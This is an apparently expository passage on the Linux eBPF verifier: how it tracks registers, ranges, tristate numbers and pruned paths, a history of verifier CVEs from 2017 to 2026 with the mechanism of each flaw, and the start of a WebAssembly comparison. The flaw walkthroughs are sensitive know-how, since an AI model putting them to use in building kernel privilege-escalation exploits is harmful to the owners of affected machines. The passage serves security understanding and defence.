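The eBPF verifier is more precise than Java's because it tracks each path through a program separately, while Java's merges the states of two paths where they meet. Suppose a program picks a 64-byte buffer and the length 64 on one branch, and an 8-byte buffer and the length 8 on the other. A merged state would allow the length 64 with the 8-byte buffer, so the verifier would have to reject the program. Tracking the paths separately keeps each length with its own buffer, but the number of paths can double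 at every branch.

The verifier's abstract state covers eleven registers, r0 to r10, and the program's stack. Each register is marked as uninitialised, a number or a pointer of a certain type. After a call to a kernel function, r0 holds the result, r1 to r5 become unreadable, and r6 to r9 keep their values. A program may read a stack slot only after writing to it.

### Pointers, including those that may be null

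The pointer's type determines what the program may do with it.

| What the pointer refers to | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Context, the kernel structure that describes the event | Only the fields that this type of program may use |
| Stack | Only within the stack's limits |
| Packet | Only the bytes that the program has tested for |
| Map value | Only within the size of the value |
| Map value or null | No access until the program has tested for null |
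| Socket, a network connection in the kernel | The program must release it before it ends |

The fifth row comes from map lookups. The lookup function returns the address of a key's value if the key exists and null otherwise, so the verifier gives the result the type "map value or null". When the program compares the register with null, the verifier changes the type to "map value" on one branch and to the number 0 on the other. The program may have copied the pointer to other registers before the test, so the verifier gives all the copies a common identifier and updates them together. The Linux kernel documentation includes a program that tests for null correctly but then writes through the pointer on both branches. The verifier accepts the write on the non-null branch and rejects the program at the write on the null branch.

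Sockets need a further rule because the kernel counts how many users each socket has. A program that looks up a socket raises the count and must then lower it. If the program overwrites its only pointer to the socket, it can no longer lower the count, and the verifier rejects it for an unreleased reference.

A program can move a pointer away from its starting address, so the verifier records the pointer's offset in two parts. The fixed part is the sum of the constants that the program has added, such as the 14 in the packet reader. The variable part covers added numbers whose exact values the verifier cannot determine, and the verifier describes it with the same summaries it uses for an ordinary number.

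### Ranges and branches

A register's 64 bits can represent an unsigned number, which is never negative, or a signed one. If all 64 bits are 1, the unsigned value is 2^64 − 1 and the signed value is −1. eBPF can compare registers either way, and some of its instructions use only the lower 32 bits. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that the verifier in Linux 7.1-rc1, a test release, kept four ranges for each register, one signed and one unsigned at both 64 and 32 bits.

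When a program does arithmetic on a register, the verifier updates the register's range. If r1 lies between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. The verifier also narrows ranges at conditional jumps. If r1 lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it is greater than 10, the verifier records 11 to 15 on the path where the test is true and 5 to 10 on the other.

A signed test that a number is less than 8 also lets −1 through, and adding −1 to a pointer to the start of a buffer moves it to the byte before the buffer. An unsigned test excludes −1, because the same bits represent the largest unsigned number. In the kernel documentation's example, a program first tests that a number is less than 8 using an unsigned comparison, then that it is greater than 4 using a signed one. The first test leaves 0 to 7, which have the same value whether their bits are read as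 signed or unsigned, so the verifier can combine the results and record a range of 5 to 7.

### Tristate numbers

A range can include values that a number never takes. If a number can only be 0, 4, 8 or 12, the range 0 to 12 includes nine other values. The verifier needs finer detail to check alignment, for example that a program reads an 8-byte number only from an address divisible by 8.

A tristate number records whether each bit is known to be 0, known to be 1, or unknown. The kernel stores it as two 64-bit words, the value and the mask. A 1 in the mask marks an unknown bit, and a 1 in the value marks a bit known to be 1. A bit known to be 0 has 0 in both. When a program loads one byte into a register, the lowest eight bits are unknown and the other 56 are known to be 0. If the program then multiplies the byte by 14, the verifier records a maximum of 3,570 and a lowest bit of 0, since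 14 is even.

Debian's *tnum.c*, a copy of the kernel's source file for tristate numbers, contains the rule for adding two of them, a and b:

```
sm     = a.mask + b.mask
sv     = a.value + b.value
sigma  = sm + sv
chi    = sigma XOR sv
mu     = chi OR a.mask OR b.mask
result = (value: sv AND NOT mu, mask: mu)
```

The smallest possible sum, sv, takes every unknown bit as 0, and the largest, sigma, takes every unknown bit as 1. XOR marks the bits in which these two sums differ. The rule also marks as unknown every bit that was unknown in a or b, because a sum between the two can differ from both in a bit where they agree. For example, if a and b can each be 0 or 1, the smallest and largest sums are 0 and 2, which both end in 0 in binary, but the sum can also be 1. The last line sets the value's bits to 0 wherever the result is unknown.

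Suppose a is 4 or 5 and b is 1. In binary, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101, so only the lowest bit of a is unknown.

| Quantity | Binary | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a | value 100, mask 001 | 4 or 5 |
| b | value 001, mask 000 | exactly 1 |
| sm | 001 | 001 + 000 |
| sv | 101 | 100 + 001, the smallest sum, 5 |
| sigma | 110 | 001 + 101, the largest sum, 6 |
| chi | 011 | the two lowest bits differ |
| mu | 011 | 011 OR 001 OR 000 |
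| result | value 100, mask 011 | 1xx, where x is unknown: 4, 5, 6 or 7 |

The true sums are 5 and 6. The rule's result is sound because it contains both, but imprecise because it also contains 4 and 7. No tristate number could do better, since 5 (101) and 6 (110) differ in both of their lower bits. The range rule gives exactly 5 to 6. A value has to fit every summary of its register, so combining the two leaves only 5 and 6.

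### An index with and without a mask

Suppose r0 points to an 8-byte array in a map, and the program has already tested that r0 is not null. The program is meant to read one byte of the array, at a position it takes from a packet.

| Step | What the instruction does | Record with step 2 | Record without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads an 8-byte number from the packet into r1 | r1 is any 64-bit number | r1 is any 64-bit number |
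| 2 | Replaces r1 with r1 AND 7 | r1 is 0 to 7 | (the program omits this step) |
| 3 | Adds r1 to r0 | r0 points 0 to 7 bytes past the start | the verifier rejects the program |
| 4 | Reads one byte at r0 | the byte lies inside the array | |

The number 7 is 111 in binary, so AND with 7 clears every bit except the lowest three. The verifier records this in the tristate number and derives the range 0 to 7 from it. Without the mask, the kernel rejects step 3 with the message "math between map_value pointer and register with unbounded min value is not allowed", which *Tristate Numbers* quotes. If the program loaded a single byte from the packet and did not mask it, r1 would be between 0 and 255. The verifier would then allow the addition but reject the read in step 4. An unsigned comparison that limits r1 to 7 or less would work as well as the mask.

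Mistakes of this sort are common. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from developers' questions, bug reports, code fixes and the kernel's own tests. The program's source was at fault in 191 of them. The most frequent cause was an unbounded number used as an offset or length, which accounted for 24 cases, while missing null checks caused 19. In the other 44 rejections the source was correct. Of these, 18 needed a fix in the compiler, 14 in the environment and 12 in the verifier itself.

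The verifier rejects some safe programs because it summarises each register separately and does not record equalities or inequalities between registers. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) addresses this gap with proofs supplied alongside the program.

### Why the summaries must agree

An instruction often tightens only one summary. A signed comparison tightens the signed range, but a later memory access may depend on the unsigned one. The verifier therefore uses the summaries to tighten one another after each arithmetic instruction and comparison. For example, if the range of r1 is 2 to 6 and its tristate number is 01x0, which allows only 4 and 6, the verifier raises the lower end of the range to 4.

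Because of this exchange, every rule for every summary must be correct. The verifier keeps only the values that all the summaries allow, so if one summary leaves out a value that can occur, the correct summaries cannot bring it back. The exchange can even copy the mistake into them.

The verifier compares the summaries in pairs and passes on only part of what each contains, so it can miss some deductions. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of a range of 10 to 14 and a tristate number 1x0x, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both, but the kernel's method narrows the range only to 10 to 13. This doesn't compromise safety, but it can cause the verifier to reject a safe program.

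The range and the tristate number could contradict each other. Suppose the tristate number shows that r1 is exactly 15, its range is still 0 to 15, and the program tests whether r1 is at most 10. The test always fails, but an older version of the verifier checked only the range, concluded that the test could succeed, and analysed that path. It narrowed the range to 0 to 10, then used the tristate number to raise the lower end to 15, which gave an impossible range from 15 to 10. The verifier then discarded the range and treated r1 as any number. As a result, it could reject the whole program because of an unsafe instruction on a path that never runs.

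Such contradictions led to repeated bug reports and patches over more than three years. In one incident, valid programs of Cilium, a system that enforces network rules between containers, failed to load after a machine restarted, and a whole cluster of machines lost connectivity. Vishwanathan and colleagues' repair finds the next number above a given one that fits a tristate number. For example, suppose the range is 5 to 11 and the tristate number allows only 4 and 12. The number 5 does not fit, and the next one that does is 12, which is outside the range, so no value satisfies both and the verifier can drop the path. The kernel has adopted the function that finds the next number. The full check slowed verification by 1.48 per cent on average.

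In April 2026 the kernel's developers also reduced the number of summaries. The Linux kernel's *cnum.h* (2026) describes a range as an arc on a circle, with zero at the top, numbers running clockwise and negative numbers on the left half. The arc from −1 to 0 contains only two numbers, while an unsigned range that contains both must include every number. One arc can therefore replace a signed and an unsigned range, so each register needs two arcs (one for 64 bits and one for 32) instead of four ranges.

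The change improved how the verifier uses 64-bit and 32-bit bounds to tighten each other. For example, if a number is at most 2^32 + 5 and its lower 32 bits lie between 10 and 20, the number itself must lie between 10 and 20, because the numbers from 2^32 to 2^32 + 5 have lower halves of only 0 to 5. Eduard Zingerman explained in a Linux kernel (2026) commit message that the old code missed such deductions.

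### Skipping paths that an earlier check covers

The verifier could not check large programs if it walked every path in full, so it uses state pruning. At certain instructions, mostly around jumps and calls, it saves its abstract state. When another path reaches the same instruction, the verifier compares the new state with the saved ones. If a saved state covers every situation the new state allows, and the verifier has already found everything after that point safe, it can skip the rest of the new path.

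*Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) illustrates this with six instructions. The second either continues to the third or jumps to the fourth. Without pruning, the verifier simulates all six and then the last three again, for a total of nine. With pruning, it simulates only six, because it finds at the fourth instruction that an earlier state covers the second path.

If the saved state allowed r1 to be 0 to 10 and r1 is now 0, the earlier check covers the new path, but the reverse is not true. The verifier must also compare the arcs themselves, because an arc can leave out values between its lowest and highest. For example, a 32-bit arc may run from 2,147,483,632 up to the largest unsigned number and on past zero to 16. Its lowest value is 0 and its highest is the maximum, yet it leaves out 17 to 2,147,483,631. Comparing only the lowest and highest values would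 wrongly treat a register holding 256 to 512 as covered.

Two refinements make matches more frequent by ignoring differences that have no effect. The first, liveness tracking, arrived in Linux 4.14 in 2017. A register is live if the program may still read its present value, and dead otherwise. The verifier leaves dead registers out of the comparison. When it skips a path, it must copy the record of which registers the skipped part would have read, or it may later treat a live register as dead.

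The second refinement is precision tracking, added in Linux 5.3 in 2019. Suppose a counter is 3 on one path and 5 on another. If the program only stores the counter in a map, both values are safe and the verifier can ignore the difference. If the program uses it as the length of a copy, the difference matters. When a safety check depends on a number, the verifier marks its register as precise and goes back through the instructions that led to the check. If r1 is precise and an earlier instruction added r2 to it, r2 becomes precise too. The search for a register stops at an instruction that loads a constant into it. If the search misses a register, the verifier may skip a path on which that register holds a dangerous value.

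Pruning began as a simple optimisation in September 2014, three days after the first verifier code, and *state pruning timeline* (2026) traces how it became more complex. Developers replaced the method of finding live registers in 2025 and the corresponding method for the stack in 2026, for Linux 7.1. The stack change halved verification time for some programs.

### Limits on size and loops

Pruning does not guarantee that verification ends soon, so the verifier rejects a program if checking it takes more than a million simulated instructions. Repeat simulations of the same instruction count toward this limit, so a short program with many branches can exceed it while a much longer one without branches stays under it.

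Since Linux 5.3 the verifier has accepted bounded loops, which it simulates one iteration at a time, but it still rejects loops that never end. If a loop counts from 0 to 99, the verifier can determine at each iteration whether the counter has reached the end. A loop body of 20 instructions then uses about 2,000 of the one million instructions the verifier is allowed to process.

Developers adapt their programs to these limits. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes BMC, a program that caches data inside the kernel. Its developers had to split it into seven eBPF programs that jump from one to the next, and to cap how much data each loop could handle. The limit has risen since then. Rex also reports that developers rewrite source code to steer the compiler. In one case, the compiler shortened a load to 16 bits as an optimisation, and the verifier rejected it because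 it required the full size.

### Why the verifier keeps growing

Each new kind of eBPF program needs its own rules on which context fields it may read or write and which kernel functions it may call. Each new kernel function must declare the types of its arguments and result, and the verifier must enforce them. A new pointer type needs the most work. Developers must decide whether it can be null, what arithmetic it permits, when it expires and whether the program must release it, and the pruning code must be able to compare it. Types also combine with flags, such as one marking pointers the verifier does not trust. In August 2026 Daniel Borkmann, one of eBPF's maintainers, removed a list of exact pointer types, writing in the commit message that it "cannot keep up with the flag combinations the verifier produces" (Linux kernel, 2026).

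According to Huang and colleagues, the verifier in Linux 6.11, released in 2024, has more than 22,000 lines, eleven times the size of the first version. They say support for one new form of loop took 595 lines in 2023.

| Linux version | Lines of verifier code |
|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | about 2,000 (from the ratio that Huang and colleagues give) |
| 6.11 (2024) | more than 22,000 |
| 7.1 (2026) | about 28,000 |

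The last figure comes from Torvalds in *Pull bpf updates from Alexei Starovoitov*. Developers moved 8,000 lines out of the verifier's main file, leaving 20,000. The lines may not all have been counted the same way, but the trend is clear. In *Merge branch 'bpf-split-verifier-c'*, Starovoitov called the file "huge", regretted that developers had not split it long before, and warned that splitting it further would be harder.

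Line counts partly overstate the difficulty. *bpf verifier complexity* (2019), which its author later extended to newer kernels, shows that the verifier grew from 32 functions to 414, most of them very simple. Some of the code checks nothing and only rewrites accepted programs, for example to make division by zero harmless. However, the ten most complex functions have become more complex. In Linux 6.3, the function that walks through the program had 95 independent paths through its own code.

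Much of the verifier's growth comes from corrections. Red Hat Research's *BPF SECURITY POSTER* (2023) counted 723 changes to the verifier between December 2014 and November 2022, and about 70 per cent of them added features or fixed faults. Nobody has written a complete formal specification to check such changes against, as *SafeBPF* (2024) points out, so the code is the only full statement of many of the rules.

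## eBPF verifier flaws from 2017 to 2026

*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* notes that developers change the verifier's code heavily in every kernel release. Some of these changes have made the verifier accept unsafe programs. In each case below, the verifier's abstract state left out a value that a register or stack slot could hold, so it checked later memory accesses against its own record while the processor used the real value. The errors were in the arithmetic on numbers, the rules for pointer types, or the decision to skip a path. Developers have fixed all of these flaws.

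### Constants and lower halves

In December 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, reported eight flaws in the verifier. According to LWN's *Privilege escalation via eBPF in Linux 4.9 and beyond*, one affected Linux 4.9 and the other seven had come in with Linux 4.14, which was then a few weeks old. Developers had largely rewritten the verifier's code for tracking values in that release.

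One of the flaws Horn reported, CVE-2017-16995, concerned an instruction that loads a constant into a register. The constant has 32 bits and the register has 64, so the processor has to fill the upper half. The 64-bit version of the instruction fills it with copies of the constant's sign bit, which keeps a negative number negative, while the 32-bit version fills it with zeros. The verifier assumed that both versions copied the sign bit.

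| Instruction | Bits in the register | Value in the register | Value in the verifier's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit load of −1 | 64 ones | −1 | −1 |
| 32-bit load of −1 | 32 zeros, then 32 ones | 4,294,967,295 | −1 |

A positive constant gets zeros either way because its sign bit is 0, so the error affected only negative constants. After a 32-bit load of −1, the record was wrong by more than four billion, and so was any range the verifier derived from it. Horn's patch, *bpf* (2017), added seven lines and removed one so that the verifier copied the sign bit only for the 64-bit load. Horn noted that from Linux 4.14 onwards, ordinary users could exploit the flaw unless the administrator had barred them from loading programs. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2017-16995*, such a user could read and write arbitrary memory and gain further privileges.

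Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-16996* (2017) describes a related flaw in the same code. The verifier mishandled truncation, the shortening of a number to fit a smaller register size, which let local users corrupt the kernel's memory.

The lower halves of registers also caused the next two flaws. Some conditional jumps, called jmp32 instructions, compare only the lower 32 bits of a register. One developer wrote a change titled "bpf: Provide better register bounds after jmp32 instructions" so that the verifier could infer more from these jumps. Beattie (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, identified this change as the origin of a flaw that Manfred Paul demonstrated in March 2020.

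The new code took the lower halves of a range's two ends as the limits for the lower half of every number in between. Suppose r1 lies between 1 and 2^32 + 1. Both ends have a lower half of 1, so the verifier concluded that the lower half of r1 was exactly 1. But the range also includes 2, whose lower half is 2, and its numbers cover every possible lower half. In his account of the flaw, *CVE-2020-8835* (2020), Paul calls errors of this sort "rather subtle misbehaviors".

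The flaw did not last long. According to MITRE's *CVE-2020-8835* (2020), it affected Linux 5.5 before 5.5.14, 5.6 before 5.6.1, and 5.4.7 to 5.4.28, part of the older series to which the developers had copied the improvement. Few Linux distributions shipped the faulty code, according to a community member's assessment reproduced by Vulners.

Linux 5.7 gave the lower half of each register its own 32-bit ranges, which the verifier updates separately from the 64-bit ranges. This change introduced CVE-2021-3490, which Paul also found. Cascardo's *CVE-2021-3490* (2021) reported that the verifier did not update the 32-bit ranges after AND, OR and XOR. Wiz's *CVE-2021-3490* traces the problem to operands whose lower halves are both known constants. In that case, the function for 32-bit ranges did nothing and relied on the function for 64-bit ranges to record the result, but the 64-bit function did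 so only if it knew all 64 bits of both operands.

Suppose the lower half of r1 is 5, the lower half of r2 is 1, and both upper halves are unknown. The program replaces r1 with r1 AND r2. In binary, 101 AND 001 is 001, so the processor leaves 1 in the lower half of r1, but the verifier's 32-bit function left the range for that half at exactly 5.

Debian's *CVE-2021-3490* records that the errors for AND and OR were introduced with the new 32-bit ranges. A commit titled "bpf:Fix a verifier failure with xor" added the error for XOR three versions later, in Linux 5.10. Its developer was trying to make the verifier handle a harmless program and copied the existing mistake to XOR.

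A 2026 flaw also came from a change that made the verifier more precise. When a program combined a number that could only be 0 or −1 with a constant through AND or OR, the verifier split its analysis into two paths and used an exact value on each. *CVE-2026-31413*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, contains the kernel developers' explanation of the error. The verifier analyzed the instruction normally on the path for −1. On the path for 0, it skipped the instruction and kept the value 0, because 0 AND any constant is 0. This shortcut is wrong for OR, as the table shows for the constant 8.

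| Instruction | r1 before | r1 afterwards | Verifier's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 AND 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r1 AND 8 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| r1 OR 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| r1 OR 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the verifier recorded 0 where the register held 8, and a program could use the difference to reach memory outside a map. The fix starts the saved path at the instruction itself, so the verifier works out the result by its ordinary rules, whichever operation it is.

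### A pointer type missing from a list

Chen and colleagues chose CVE-2022-23222 as their example of a mistake about pointers. When a program tests a pointer that may be null, the verifier updates its record of every copy of that pointer, which is correct only if the copies are still equal. The verifier must therefore forbid arithmetic on the pointer until the program has tested it.

The function that checks pointer arithmetic contained a list of forbidden types and allowed every type that was not on it. Linux 5.8 introduced new nullable types, including the result of a function that reserves space in a ring buffer, a queue through which eBPF programs pass data to ordinary programs. Nobody added that type to the list. Chen and colleagues show how the record and the register part:

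| Step | What the program does | r1 when the reservation fails | Verifier's record of r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves space; r0 holds the result | (not yet set) | (not yet set) |
| 2 | Copies r0 to r1 | 0 | memory or null, same identifier as r0 |
| 3 | Adds 1 to r1 | 1 | memory or null, same identifier as r0 |
| 4 | Tests r0 and finds null | 1 | 0 |

The verifier should have rejected the program at step 3. According to Chen and colleagues, an attacker could turn the mismatch of 1 at step 4 into arbitrary reads and writes.

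Because the list named only the forbidden types, the omission caused no trouble for anyone writing an honest program. If the list had named the permitted types instead, the verifier would have rejected arithmetic on the new pointers even after a null check, and the first developer to try it would have complained. Sohr's Java flaw of 1999 also came from accepting code by default, since Sun's verifier accepted any instruction that its analysis had not reached.

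### Paths skipped by mistake

If the verifier wrongly treats an earlier state as covering a new path, it never checks the rest of that path with the values that can occur there.

Horn found an early case, CVE-2017-17864, which Openwall (2017) describes in an archived message about Debian's kernels. A saved state with an unknown number in r1 covers every state with a number in r1, but the faulty verifier also let it cover a state in which r1 held a pointer, and so skipped checking that path. This did not make memory accesses unsafe, because a program may not use an unknown number as an address. But the verifier must also keep ordinary users' programs from disclosing kernel addresses, and it lets programs disclose numbers. On the skipped path, a program could therefore pass an address to its user, who could then use it to exploit other flaws.

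CVE-2026-43009 was a flaw in precision tracking, the backward search that marks which numbers pruning must compare. The search treated atomic fetch instructions as plain stores, which only read the register. An atomic fetch changes a value in memory and returns the old value to a register in one indivisible operation.

NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-43009* includes the verifier's logs for a short program from before and after the fix. The search starts at step 6, where the program adds r2 to a pointer, and goes back through the earlier steps.

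| Step | What the instruction does | Search before the repair | Search after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts 8 in r1 | (not reached) | Finds the constant 8 and stops |
| 2 | Stores r1 in a stack slot | (not reached) | Follows the slot's value to r1 |
| 3 | Puts 0 in r2 | Finds the constant 0 and stops | Passes over it |
| 4 | Adds r2 to the slot and returns the slot's old value in r2 | Keeps looking for r2 | Follows r2 to the slot |
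| 5 | Copies the stack pointer to r3 | Passes over it | Passes over it |
| 6 | Adds r2 to r3 | Starts with r2 | Starts with r2 |

Step 6 depends on the 8 from the stack slot. The old search stopped at the 0 in step 3, so it never marked the slot. Suppose another path reaches step 4 with 4,000 in the slot. The saved state has 8 there, but without the mark the verifier can ignore the difference and skip the path, although r2 will be 4,000 when the program adds it to the pointer. Wiz's *CVE-2026-43009* dates the flaw from Linux 5.12, released in 2021, to the repair in 6.19.12, about five years later.

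The last case, CVE-2026-53081, came from the verifier's tracking of relationships between registers. For most purposes the verifier summarises each register separately, but since Linux 6.11 it has also recorded when two registers differ by a constant. If r3 is r2 + 10 and the program has checked that r2 is less than 5, the verifier can infer that r3 is less than 15, as long as the addition does not overflow.

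To record the relation, the verifier gives r2 and r3 a common label and adds a flag to the label of r3. When it compares a saved state with a new one, the labels may differ, so it pairs them up and checks that the pairs are consistent. NVD's *CVE-2026-53081* gives this example:

| | Saved state | New state | Pair that the verifier noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | r3 = r2 + 10 | r3 = r4 + 10 | |
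| Label of r2 | A | B | A with B |
| Label of r3 | A, flagged | C, flagged | flagged A with flagged C |

The verifier treated the flagged label as unrelated to the plain one, so it did not detect that it had paired A with both B and C, and it accepted the saved state as covering the new one. But in the new state r3 depends on r4, so testing that r2 is less than 5 does not limit r3. If a later memory access relied on r3 being less than 15, the verifier had checked that access only for the saved state. The fix makes the verifier compare the plain labels too.

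The label pairing and the backward search exist to let the verifier skip more paths or accept more programs. A simple test that loads one program and checks the ranges of its registers would miss both flaws, because the error appears only when a second path arrives with a different history.

### What 2,766 fixes show

Measuring how common each kind of mistake is requires many cases. Chen and colleagues collected 11,388 records dated 2016 to 2025, then filtered out irrelevant ones and linked duplicates, leaving 2,766 entries.

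| Component | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1,851 | 66.9% |
| Verifier | 520 | 18.8% |
| JIT compilers | 222 | 8.0% |
| User-space tools | 172 | 6.2% |

The components add up to 2,765, one short of the total. Elsewhere in the study, Chen and colleagues give only 389 entries for the verifier out of 2,234, or 17.4 per cent, which is close to the share in the table. The smaller total roughly matches the number of entries they assigned to a middle-level class of weakness, so it may leave out those that fitted no such class.

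Of the entries that Chen and colleagues call vulnerabilities, 2,439, or 88.2 per cent, are commits that fixed something in the kernel. Another 197 come from the National Vulnerability Database and 130 from syzbot, the kernel's automated testing service. Scripts sorted the commits by their messages and the files they changed, and two researchers reviewed the doubtful cases. The study did not test whether an attacker could exploit each fault. The second most common specific weakness in the collection, with 256 entries, is the use of a null pointer, which in a modern kernel usually causes only a crash. A fault that took several commits to repair can appear more than once, and a check of 200 commits found 5 per cent duplicates.

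The counts are therefore better evidence of where developers make mistakes than of how often attackers can break in. To find the causes, Chen and colleagues examined a sample of 642 entries by hand and attributed 114 to the verifier.

| What went wrong in the verifier | Entries (of 114) | Flaw of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges and other reasoning about numbers | 30 | CVE-2020-8835 |
| Pointers and other types | 29 | CVE-2022-23222 |
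| Merging of states, pruning, rewriting of programs | 21 | CVE-2017-17864 |
| Programming errors in the verifier itself | 20 | |
| Descriptions of what kernel functions do | 14 | |

The last row covers functions that a program calls. The verifier relies on a description of the arguments they accept and the results they return instead of analysing their code, so if a description is wrong, the verifier reaches a wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound.

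No single kind of mistake dominates. Handling numbers perfectly would have prevented only about a quarter of the sampled verifier failures. The sample is biased, however, because Chen and colleagues took at least 50 entries from each class of weakness they included and left out every class with fewer than 100 entries. A proportional sample would have included about 35 type conversion errors, which are more common in the verifier than elsewhere, so the table may overstate the share of pointer and type errors.

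A large share of the flaws are in the runtime, which limits what better verification can achieve. CVE-2022-50219, for example, was a flaw in how the kernel detaches an eBPF program from a control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. If the kernel ran out of memory partway through, its recovery code put a pointer to the program's attachment back into a list, and the kernel then freed the attachment. The list still pointed to the freed memory, which the kernel could reuse for something else. The verifier could not prevent this by checking the eBPF program, because the flaw could occur even if the program was correct.

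### Which flaws gave root

The evidence of harm varies a good deal from one eBPF verifier CVE to the next, although listing them by date makes them look like a steady stream of ways to take over Linux machines.

| Flaw | Strongest result that the sources here report |
|---|---|
| CVE-2017-16995 and the other flaws of December 2017 | A public exploit that combined several of them gave root |
| CVE-2020-8835 | Paul went from a standard user to root in a contest |
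| CVE-2021-3490 | Paul showed that it allowed reads and writes outside permitted kernel memory |
| CVE-2022-23222 | Chen and colleagues describe a route to arbitrary reads and writes |
| CVE-2026-31413 | The kernel's developers call the mismatch exploitable |
| CVE-2026-43009 | The kernel's developers describe wrongly skipped paths |
| CVE-2026-53081 | The kernel's developers argue that flaws of this type are generally exploitable |

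In at least two rows, those for 2017 and 2020, an ordinary user became root. Paul demonstrated his attack at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for attacks on current software, and won $30,000. He reported CVE-2021-3490 through the contest's organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative. The sources for the 2026 flaws explain each error and assess its consequences, but include no demonstration.

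Since 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned CVE numbers themselves, giving one to almost any fix that might affect security. Before that, a flaw usually got a number because a researcher or a Linux distributor asked for one. Three numbered verifier flaws within three months of 2026 therefore do not show that the verifier has become worse. Fixes have come steadily, but public demonstrations that an ordinary user could become root have been much rarer.

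None of these sources reports an attack on a real victim. MITRE's *CVE-2026-53081* (2026) includes an October 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which rated known exploitation of that flaw as "none" and its possible technical impact as "total". For the older flaws, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred. An intruder needs an account or a foothold on the machine before they can use a verifier flaw, and an investigation may establish how they got in but not how they became root. The need for a foothold also helps explain the contrast with Java, whose sandbox flaws criminals could exploit through any web page the victim visited.

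### Why ordinary users lost access

In December 2017, administrators could keep ordinary users from exploiting any of Horn's eight flaws by using a Linux setting, kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled, to stop those users from loading eBPF programs. LWN reported that Ben Hutchings, of Debian's kernel team, recommended this while the fixes were still on their way into the main kernel. Red Hat and Ubuntu gave the same advice in their entries on the two flaws in constants and truncation. The official record of CVE-2020-8835 also lists a workaround that blocks the loading of programs.

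One argument for refusing ordinary users access to eBPF by default was that few of them would lose anything, since they could load only restricted socket filters, while any error in the growing verifier could give root access to anyone with an account. For some years, each administrator or distributor decided whether to refuse access. Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, made refusal the default. Pawan Gupta, an engineer at Intel, proposed the change, mainly because ordinary users' programs could help set up attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them. He added that many distributions had already closed access.

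Under the new default, the kernel refuses ordinary users' programs before the verifier's decision matters, so a false acceptance no longer gives those users anything. Only administrators and the users they authorize can still load programs, and a bad program adds little to the power administrators already have. Java's developers took a different route to a similar position. They kept the verifier but gave up the promise that outsiders' code could run safely inside the virtual machine. In both systems, the verifier still catches honest mistakes.

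The change affects how serious a verifier flaw appears to be. For example, CVE-2026-53081 has two ratings on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

| | Kernel developers | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 7.8 (high) | 6.4 (medium) |
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Rights that the attacker needs | Low | High |
| Possible harm to secrecy, integrity and availability | High | High |

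Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* rates the flaw "Moderate" and gives one reason, that only root can use eBPF on Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-8835 kernel* (2020) had rated Paul's flaw high. Restricting eBPF to root cannot explain the whole difference, because Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3490 kernel* (2021) already rated Paul's next flaw medium. Red Hat also applies the argument inconsistently. Its *CVE-2026-43009* (2026) also rates the atomic fetch flaw "Moderate", but the draft score of 7.0 assumes an attacker with low privileges.

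The kernel's developers agree that loading the dangerous program takes special rights. They give a higher score because an administrator can use BPF tokens to delegate the right to load eBPF programs to a container. A container's users may have root's powers inside it and almost none outside, and a verifier flaw could let them reach the kernel that all the containers on the machine share. The developers consider this setup realistic, and they score the most severe scenario that is still reasonable. Red Hat instead scores its own product as shipped.

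Each rating is defensible for a particular kind of machine. On a company server where only administrators load programs, CVE-2026-53081 is a reason to update at the next convenient time. On a machine that runs containers for several customers and gives them tokens, it is close to as serious as CVE-2017-16995 was in 2017, because the bytecode again comes from people the machine's owner does not trust.

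## WebAssembly's simpler check and the flaws that remained

The eBPF verifier has grown more than tenfold since 2014, partly because it must show in advance that a program's memory accesses stay within bounds. WebAssembly's designers left that work out of their validator, which checks only types and the structure of the code. The engine, the part of a browser or other host that compiles and runs the module, catches out-of-bounds accesses at run time. Rossberg and colleagues called their type system "embarrassingly simple" and fitted its rules on one page, while the Java specification of the time took more than 150 pages to describe bytecode verification.

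### Blocks instead of free jumps

A jump in Java bytecode can lead to any instruction in the same method, so the verifier must work out which paths meet there and what types each path brings. A WebAssembly function consists of nested blocks, and a branch can target only a block that encloses it, identified by counting outwards from 0 for the innermost. Execution then continues after the end of an ordinary block or returns to the start of a loop.

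Some errors are therefore impossible to express in WebAssembly, such as a branch into the middle of an instruction or into a block from outside.

Each block also declares which values it takes from the stack and which it leaves there. In the first version of WebAssembly, a block took none and left at most one. If a block declares one 32-bit integer as its result and two paths lead out of it, the validator checks each path against that declaration and rejects the function if either leaves a floating-point number instead. It never compares the paths with each other, so it has no types to merge. Java's StackMapTable does a similar job, but Sun added it eleven years after Java's release, to a format that already allowed free jumps.

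The validator needs to visit each loop only once because the declaration fixes what the stack holds at the start of every iteration. It also doesn't have to track local variables that change type or lack a value, because each one has a single type for the whole function and the engine sets it to zero at the start.

WebAssembly's simple check makes more work for compilers. A C switch statement, for example, becomes several nested blocks and an instruction that picks one of them by number. The compiler also has to rearrange loops with two entrances, because WebAssembly cannot express them. Rossberg and colleagues found that such loops were rare when they built a WebAssembly back end for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework.

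### Checking an addition

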